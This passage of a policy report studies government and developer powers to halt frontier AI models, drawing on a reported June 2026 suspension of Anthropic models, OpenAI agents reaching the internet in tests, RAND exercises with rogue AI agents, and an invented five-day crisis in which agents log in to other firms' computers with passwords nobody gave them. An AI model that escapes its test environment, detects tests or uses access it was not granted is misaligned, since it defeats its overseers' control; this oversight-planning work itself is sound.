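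Officials could also avoid these checks by making informal demands instead of issuing orders. The telephone demand of 12 June had a 90-minute deadline and no paperwork, and a more timid company might have obeyed it. The law should treat any demand with a deadline as an order, so that officials must give their reasons within a day. The checks also don't stop officials from protecting a friendly company by leaving its dangerous model running. When an evaluator or employee formally warns of an imminent danger, officials should have to record within 24 hours why they did or did not act, and send the record to the independent official.

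The hardest abuse to prevent is a series of orders, each issued for a new reason as the previous one lapses. The law could require the independent official to approve any second order against the same developer within 30 days. That would delay the response to a real second emergency, possibly by several hours.

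## Keeping the halt in place and deciding when to restart

A halt that passes every legal check must still withstand pressure from people who want the model back. In June 2026, they organised within two days. On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The British government lobbied for an exemption the same weekend, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, as The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports.

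### Pressure from the second day

Rivals gained traffic during the halt, but the halt was only part of the reason. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of the Chinese GLM models rose to 6.7%. But a new GLM model came out four days after the halt began, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would probably have won customers anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before the launch, so part of the fall was the loss of a three-day launch boost.

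Investors may have worried more than customers did. On 18 June, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its revenue forecast for Anthropic unchanged because the company's older models were still running. But it cut its estimate of the chance of a stock market listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic listed in November 2026. A developer preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to settle quickly, whether or not its engineers have found the fault.

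The missing end date made planning difficult. FutureSearch's 80% range for Fable 5's return ran from late June 2026 to the end of January 2027. A business may wait if it expects to lose a supplier for two weeks, but it has to start moving to another if the loss could last seven months.

Officials can also lose confidence in their own order. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of those involved in the June order later thought the document behind it was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Officials should end a halt because of new evidence like this, not because of lobbying, but outsiders may be unable to tell which changed an official's mind. Anyone who wants to lift a halt early should therefore have to write down what they have learned since the order.

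The halt may delay the repair, because engineers often need to run the model to find the fault. Anthropic's foreign employees, for example, could not use Mythos 5 again until the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An order should let named investigators run the model from the first hour, on isolated machines that log all activity. If the model may be acting against its operators, the investigators should also remove its tools and keep its weights on those machines.

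### What users lost in June 2026

Security teams had the clearest complaint. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in Transformer that the Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had been patched. About 1,500 still needed patches, so defenders probably had enough work to do during two weeks without the newest models. But defenders also use such models to explain flaws and check repairs, as CEPA points out, so losing them could slow the patching.

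Companies with international staff faced a different problem. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction could split teams and push workarounds into "less transparent channels". An engineer who loses access to an approved model might paste the company's code into an unapproved one, where neither the employer nor the government can see what happens to it.

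The evidence about hospitals is thin. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, according to CXM's *What Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026). The Next Web reports that hospitals had built the model into their workflows, but a pilot is more plausible because the model had been public for only three days. Neither account names a hospital or describes harm to a patient. Hospitals had also begun using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that they were among about 150 organisations, including power and water utilities, that gained access in early June.

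June 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if hospitals lost a model on a Friday evening after using it for a year. By then, staff might have forgotten the older procedure, or the hospitals might have cut the jobs of those who knew it.

### Fallbacks

An earlier model from the same developer is usually the quickest replacement, because customers can keep their contract and most of their software. Anthropic left all its other models running in June. But an older model may have the same fault. Every model Anthropic later tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that demonstration was the danger, moving users to an older model did not reduce it.

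A second supplier gives better protection against a shared fault, but it may not have room for everyone. Suppose the halted model handles 20% of the market's work, and the other suppliers handle the remaining 80% while running at 90% of their capacity. At full capacity they could handle about 89%, so they can take on less than half of the displaced work. Hospitals and emergency services should reserve capacity by contract, or they will be competing with every other customer when the halt begins.

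Customers also need to check in advance that the second model gives acceptable answers to their own questions. They will probably have to arrange this themselves, because lawyers at Bristows, cited by CXM, found that most suppliers' standard terms leave customers with the risk of a regulatory shutdown.

A hospital could also run an openly released model on its own computers. No supplier can withdraw such a model, which makes it a dependable fallback but also puts it beyond the reach of most halt orders. For the first few hours, the safest fallback may be a procedure that needs no AI.

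### How an exemption can undo the halt

Some customers kept access to Mythos Preview, a powerful model, in June because the order did not name it. About 200 organisations were eligible for the preview. Cisco and the security company Dragos still had it after the order, while Anthropic told the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that it would not get the access it had been offered, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who would have access. Keeping the preview available may have helped cyber defenders, but if it had shared a serious fault with Mythos 5, the halt would have left a faulty model in use at an unknown number of organisations.

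The government later made a deliberate exemption in a letter of 26 June, which listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Commerce could change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

A list that long is hard to secure. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the halt, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is:

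1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With ten organisations, it is about 10%. The risk is realistic, because reports of unauthorised access to Mythos appeared soon after its introduction (heise online, *Anthropic's AI Mythos*).

Exemptions make most sense when the danger comes from malicious users, since officials can exempt only users they trust. They make much less sense when the model itself may act against its operators, because it would still be unsafe in the hands of a trusted user such as a hospital. In that case, even a critical service should move to its fallback.

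An exemption should cover a task rather than a whole organisation. A hospital might keep a tool that summarises patient records while its software developers lose access. Each exemption should expire after 72 hours unless the user shows that the fallback still isn't working. Officials should settle the list of eligible services before a crisis, because almost every large customer will claim to be critical once a crisis begins.

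### The bank holiday of March 1933

In early 1933, frightened depositors were withdrawing cash from banks across the United States. The government shut down the entire banking industry, which everyone depended on, and restarted it within days. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) reconstructs the episode.

| Date in 1933 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 February | Michigan's governor closes the state's banks |
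| 4 March | Franklin Roosevelt becomes president; by now every state has closed banks or restricted withdrawals |
| 5 March | Roosevelt proclaims a national closure for 6 to 9 March |
| 9 March | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt extends the closure by three days |
| 12 March | Roosevelt explains the reopening plan on the radio |
| 13 March | Banks with a Treasury licence reopen in the 12 Federal Reserve cities |
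| 14 March | Licensed banks reopen in other cities with a clearing house |
| 15 March onwards | Licensed banks reopen elsewhere |
| 12 April | The first round of licensing ends, with 4,215 banks still closed |

The state closures had made the panic worse. Cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, and almost all of the increase came after Michigan closed its banks. The historian Robert Lynn Fuller, whom the Cato Institute cites, also found that depositors became hysterical after the states imposed restrictions. A national closure might have come sooner, but the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, would not act without Roosevelt's public endorsement, according to Financial History (2023).

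When the banks reopened, people queued to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February. Roosevelt had told them that only sound banks would reopen, but the government could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. The economist Barrie Wigmore, whom Silber quotes, found "no standards" for deciding which banks should reopen.

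Silber argues that depositors returned because the government had in effect guaranteed their money. The new law let the Federal Reserve lend emergency currency against a much wider range of bank assets. On 11 March the Treasury also passed on Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover any losses on those loans. Bankers and newspapers concluded that deposits in a licensed bank were safe. On 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure, the Dow rose 15.34%.

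Silber's explanation fits the speed of the recovery, but his evidence for what people believed comes largely from The New York Times, which most depositors did not read. Many of them may have trusted the president's speech. Wigmore and another economist, Peter Temin, gave the bank holiday little credit and attributed the later rise in share prices to the falling dollar, but their account does not explain why so much cash came back in March.

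An AI authority could copy the licensing used to reopen banks in 1933. Banks reopened separately, so the government could keep 4,215 doubtful ones closed for a month without delaying the rest. Similarly, after a fault that affects several developers, officials could release each model as it passed inspection. The bank closure also ran three days past its original deadline without causing a new panic, although depositors had little choice but to wait.

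The guarantee is much harder to copy. A believable promise made the banks safer because fear was part of what made them unsafe, but a promise can't fix a faulty AI model. The guarantee also protected depositors if the Treasury mistakenly licensed a weak bank. Nobody can protect people in the same way from a model that helps to cause a catastrophe, so the inspection before a restart has to be much better than the one in 1933.

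### Restart criteria

The order should state five conditions for returning the model to use.

1. *Engineers have found the cause or set limits on it.* They may not know why the model misbehaves, but they must be able to show which uses set off the behaviour and block them.
2. *Someone other than the developer has tested the fix.* Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined it. Testers should also look for variations, because an attacker who finds one method blocked will try another. CAISI was independent of Anthropic but belonged to the department that had ordered the halt, so a tester outside both would have been better.
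3. *Monitoring for the original problem is working.* After OpenAI's restart in July 2026, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led the company to stop the tests.
4. *A named person signs.* Several people may have to approve a restart, and each may assume that another has checked the facts. One of them should sign a statement that the first three conditions are met and attach the test results.
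5. *The model returns in stages, with a stated condition for stopping again.* The first users should be testers and a small group with good fallbacks of their own.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose the model misbehaves once in every 100,000 sessions on average. A trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of showing the problem, so a trial without a failure would be very weak evidence that the fault is gone. A trial of 300,000 sessions has about a 95% chance. As a rough rule, a stage should run for three times the average number of sessions per failure.

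That rule works for faults that occur by accident during ordinary use but not for jailbreaks, so skilled testers also have to attack the model during each stage.

The early stages of a restart also have to test the safeguards that later stages will rely on. In June, selected organisations got Mythos 5 back four days before the government cleared Fable 5. But Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so those four days did little to test Fable 5's new filter.

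Officials should suspend the order during the staged return rather than cancel it. If the original behaviour recurs even once, or the monitoring fails, the halt should resume without a new decision. Lutnick's only stated condition on 26 June was "should circumstances change", which gave neither Anthropic nor its customers any idea what would trigger another halt.

### When the order expires and nobody knows the cause

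Investigators may still be looking for the cause when the order expires. Officials can then lift the halt, renew it in full, or choose something in between, and the best choice depends on what the investigators have found.

| What investigators know | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Which uses set off the behaviour, but not why | Return the model without those uses, and keep looking for the cause |
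| An independent team cannot reproduce the behaviour, and the original logs have an innocent explanation | Return the model in stages |
| An independent team cannot reproduce the behaviour, but the original logs still look dangerous | Return it only to testers, because the model may be detecting the tests |
| The behaviour is real and serious, and nobody can predict when it will recur | Extend the halt, if an independent official agrees |

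Natalizumab returned to the market on terms like those in the first row because patients could accept a known risk to themselves. Users of an AI model can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone it might harm, so officials should allow this kind of return only when the blocked uses account for nearly all the danger.

A request to extend the halt should name the next test, its date, and the result that would end the halt. If investigators have no useful test left, they will probably learn nothing from another two weeks. The developer should then retire that version, keep its weights for research, and move customers permanently to an earlier model or a newly trained one. Retiring a popular public model is expensive, though retiring an internal one may cost little.

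An order may also lapse because officials missed a deadline. The developer would then be free to restore full service that day, with the fault still in the model. Developers should agree beforehand that a lapse allows only the first stage of restoring service until the named person has signed.

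## Testing the authority with drills and a worked five-day crisis

A halt works only if people answer their phones, agree to act and find the right controls, often at night. Drills can test this before a crisis. Several kinds of drill are necessary, because a developer may have engineers who can carry out a halt quickly but nobody willing to order one.

### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is an unannounced call to everyone who can authorise a halt. Organisers pick an hour at random, contact them all at once, and record how long it takes until enough of them have proved who they are. Each person should also sign a dummy order, because someone may answer the phone but not have their signing key with them. The test doesn't halt any AI system, so an agency can run it every month.

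In a table-top exercise, people talk through an imagined emergency. Observers learn how the group handles disputed evidence and whether its members agree on who is in charge, but the exercise doesn't test whether a model would actually stop.

The authority needs to run a live stop, in which it sends a real order to halt a low-stakes model, such as an old version with few users, and engineers carry it out. In a real halt, engineers can't easily tell whether they have found every copy, because nobody knows the total. In a drill, the organisers can secretly start 20 extra copies beforehand and count how many the engineers find. Such a drill might have shown OpenAI that its searches missed rarely used checkpoints.

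The most demanding test is a full transfer, in which the main team gives its powers to the stand-in team for a day and may not help. This is likely to reveal problems such as a missing password or an outdated phone number.

Table-top exercises test decisions and live stops test machinery, so a good score in one should not make up for a bad score in the other. OpenAI had trouble with the decision in June 2026, when its staff let the test continue, and with the machinery in July, when they took days to stop every version of the model.

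### What AI exercises in 2025 and 2026 found

Two sets of table-top exercises by the research institute RAND provide the most detail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading.

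The players wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. The United States could hardly do both. The players did identify some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Officials may therefore be able to order some halts before they know who is to blame.

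All four groups doubted that the government could shut down the threatened machines on a large scale. They preferred to stop only the riskiest ones, but did not know which those were. They also wanted a response plan written before the crisis. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The others were analysts, and nine of the 12 people in one session were junior analysts. The game also jumped from the attack to a week later, so it skipped the days when a shutdown authority would be used most.

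*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the second set, which involved senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of its own. The officials had no independent way to judge the model and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were too slow to help.

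Halfway through, the organisers added an equally capable, openly released model. The government then lost its leverage over the first developer, and halting the first model would have achieved much less. Because the players were serving officials, these sessions are probably better evidence than the American ones of how governments would behave, though each group faced the crisis only once.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Some scales now exist. China's guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, define four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Institute for Security and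 Technology, an American think tank, proposes five warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and isolated incidents in real use count towards level 2. By that wording, what OpenAI first saw in May 2026 might have stayed at level 1 because it came from a test, even though the agents had reached the internet. A scale for deciding when to halt a system should also take into account whether the system has got out of its test environment.

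Less public detail is available about other exercises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full day of scenarios that the Canadian think tank ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that its teams work through possible emergencies, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. The industry planning that Curi describes focuses on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow a disaster, and does not test whether the companies can stop a model.

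Studies of preparedness mostly recommend holding more exercises. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills, with plans revised whenever a drill exposes a weakness. CNAS wants government, companies and nonprofits to practise together. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures and train staff to use them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* points out that the US pandemic office's legal duties include drills, and suggests similar ones for AI. A legal duty would help because a busy agency can easily postpone a voluntary drill.

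Observers also need to know what to look for. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for an organisation's incident policy, including who makes decisions, how staff reproduce and verify an incident, and when to watch a suspicious system instead of stopping it. An observer could turn each topic into a question and see whether the players can answer it without opening the manual.

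### An invented crisis, from Friday to Wednesday

The crisis below is invented, and so are its times. It starts at 6 pm on a Friday, which is hour 0.

A monitor at an AI developer shows that some of the company's own agents have entered a haulage firm's computers with passwords nobody gave them. An engineer stops those agents within the hour. By 9 pm, customers' agents running on the same public model have done the same to two more firms, so the question is whether to suspend the model for everyone. The developer telephones the government at 10 pm.

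The chief executive is on a flight until 8 am on Saturday. The official responsible for AI emergencies resigned that afternoon. The developer's engineers believe that customers left passwords in shared folders for the agents to use, but an independent evaluator at the company believes the agents went looking for them. An outside team needs until 6 pm on Sunday to establish that the evaluator is right.

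Two designs face these events:

- *Single official.* One named official can suspend a public model, but only after a confirmed incident and after consulting two colleagues. The order has no end date. At the company, only the chief executive can suspend the model. The government's part resembles the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives.
- *Two-of-five quorum.* Any two of five officials can issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. It lapses after 72 hours unless an independent official confirms it. At the company, any two of five senior staff can suspend the model.

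In both designs, engineers take five hours to close the public service and another 24 to account for every copy.

| Step | Single official | Two-of-five quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the public model is affected | Hour 3 (Friday, 9 pm) | Hour 3 (Friday, 9 pm) |
| Report reaches someone who can act | Hour 63 (Monday, 9 am) | Hour 5 (Friday, 11 pm) |
| Decide | Hour 70 (Monday, 4 pm) | Hour 6 (Friday, midnight) |
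| Deliver the order | Hour 71 (Monday, 5 pm) | Hour 6 (Friday, midnight) |
| Carry it out | Hour 76 (Monday, 10 pm) | Hour 11 (Saturday, 5 am) |
| Give written reasons | Hour 112 (Wednesday, 10 am), in court | Hour 24 (Saturday, 6 pm) |
| Verify | Hour 100 (Tuesday, 10 pm) | Hour 35 (Sunday, 5 am) |
| Hold, when a court hears a challenge | Hour 116 (Wednesday, 2 pm): the judge suspends the order | Hour 68 (Monday, 2 pm): the judge leaves the order in force |
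| Review | Never | Hour 76 (Monday, 10 pm) |
| Restart | Hour 120 (Wednesday, 6 pm), in full | Hour 111 (Wednesday, 9 am), without the agents' tools |

#### Where the single-official design fails

The chief executive lands on Saturday, hears the engineers' explanation and decides to wait. The government cannot act either until Monday morning, when its lawyers approve an acting replacement for the vacant post. The model stops 65 hours later than under the quorum design.

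Waiting for confirmation accounts for 42 of the 65 hours of delay, the vacancy for 15, and slower consultation and drafting for the other eight. A list of deputies would therefore have recovered less than a quarter of the delay. Even if the official had stayed in the job, the order would still have had to wait for Sunday evening's confirmation. At the earlier illustrative rate of $20 billion of damage over five days, about $10.8 billion of damage would occur in those 65 hours.

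On Wednesday the judge suspends the order because the government cannot show that the acting official lawfully held the power. The developer restores the full service that evening, even though nobody outside the company has tested its repair.

The hospital asks for an exemption on Tuesday morning, but the only official who can grant one is preparing for court and does not answer before the order ends.

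#### Where the quorum design fails

Three of the company's five senior staff answer within the hour, but only one wants to suspend the model. The halt happens that night only because two government officials disagree with the company's staff.

Those officials have only one order ready, for a full suspension. Removing the agents' tools, a lower rung on the ladder of measures, would probably have been enough, because the danger comes from agents logging in to other firms' computers. On Friday night, the officials could already have ordered the version of the model that returns on Wednesday. That would have kept the hospital's record-summarising tool running, because it never logs in anywhere else.

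Instead, the hospital asks for an exemption at 8 am on Saturday. An hour later the duty officer exempts the hospital's whole account, which its software developers also use. The halt passes verification on Sunday morning. That afternoon the developers' agents break into a supplier's computers, and the officer takes two hours to withdraw the exemption. Hospitals can prepare for this by deciding which AI tasks they cannot do without. GovEvents' *AI Interrupted* advertised a three-hour online exercise for 24 June 2026 that would test such minimum levels of service. Fable 5 happened to be offline at the time.

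The final problem is the 72-hour limit. If an order is signed at midnight on Friday, 48 of its 72 hours fall on the weekend. The same lawyers have to defend the order in court on Monday and prepare the papers for its confirmation, and they finish two hours before it lapses. If the hearing had run late, a necessary halt could have ended at midnight with the fault unrepaired. A seven-day order, as in the earlier timetable of checks, would leave more time.

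### If the alarm was false

If the outside team finds on Sunday evening that the three firms had given the agents permission to use the passwords, the single-official design produces the better result. Under that design the model never stops, because the law requires a confirmed incident and there was none.

Under the quorum design, the model has been off since 5 am on Saturday. The person who has to sign the restart is off duty until 6 am on Monday, so customers lose the model for 49 hours, 12 of them after the team has cleared it. At the earlier illustrative cost of $400 million for a three-day halt, including harm to people who depend on the model, the loss is:

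$400 million × 49 ÷ 72 ≈ $272 million

This compares with the $10.8 billion of damage that the quorum design prevents when the danger is real, minus $361 million for the 65 extra hours of halt. The quorum design has the lower average cost if the alarm has more than about a 2.5% chance of being real, or about 5% if a halt would prevent only half the damage. These thresholds depend on invented costs, and different facts could make either design look better. The single official would do better in a crisis with no vacancy and a string of false alarms.

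Drills should include false alarms, so that officials practise lifting a halt as well as ordering one. The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025), an article about an exercise for public-safety officials, opens with fire crews answering their third false alarm of a shift at the same building because the job requires it. A drill can safely show whether an official who has wrongly halted two models will hesitate over the third.

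### Pass marks

The marks below are for a public model under the two-of-five rule.

| Measure | Pass mark | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a quorum | Two holders within 60 minutes, in at least 11 of 12 monthly calls | Design judgement |
| Time from order to verified stop | Public access closed within 5 hours, and every copy stopped within 24 | One real case for the 5 hours; design judgement for the 24 |
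| Share of copies accounted for | All 20 of the copies that organisers planted | Design judgement |
| Time to written reasons | 24 hours after the order | Design judgement |
| Time to restart | First stage within 4 hours of clearance, at any time of the week | Design judgement |

The five-hour mark comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in slightly under five hours. That is a single case, and the developer chose to comply. The other figures are guesses, with no evidence behind them, about what would be tolerable in a five-day crisis. An authority should revise them after its first year of drills.

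A year of monthly calls is a small sample. An earlier calculation, with invented probabilities, gave a 94% chance of reaching two of the five holders within an hour. A system that good would meet the target of 11 successful calls out of 12 in about 84% of years. A system that works only 70% of the time would still pass in about 9% of years. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that the system isn't terrible, but weak evidence that it is excellent.

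The pass mark for finding copies is strict because one running copy may be enough to continue an attack. Engineers with a 90% chance of finding each planted copy will find all 20 only about 12% of the time. At 99%, they will find all 20 about 82% of the time. The organisers should hide the copies in different kinds of places, including a partner's cloud and a researcher's forgotten experiment. Otherwise the engineers may pass by getting good at only one kind of search.

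An independent evaluator should choose the dates and keep them secret, since a team that knows a drill is coming can cancel its holidays. At least one live stop a year should begin on a Friday evening. The organisers need a code word that ends the drill at once if a real emergency begins. A team that misses a target should fix the fault and repeat the test within 30 days.
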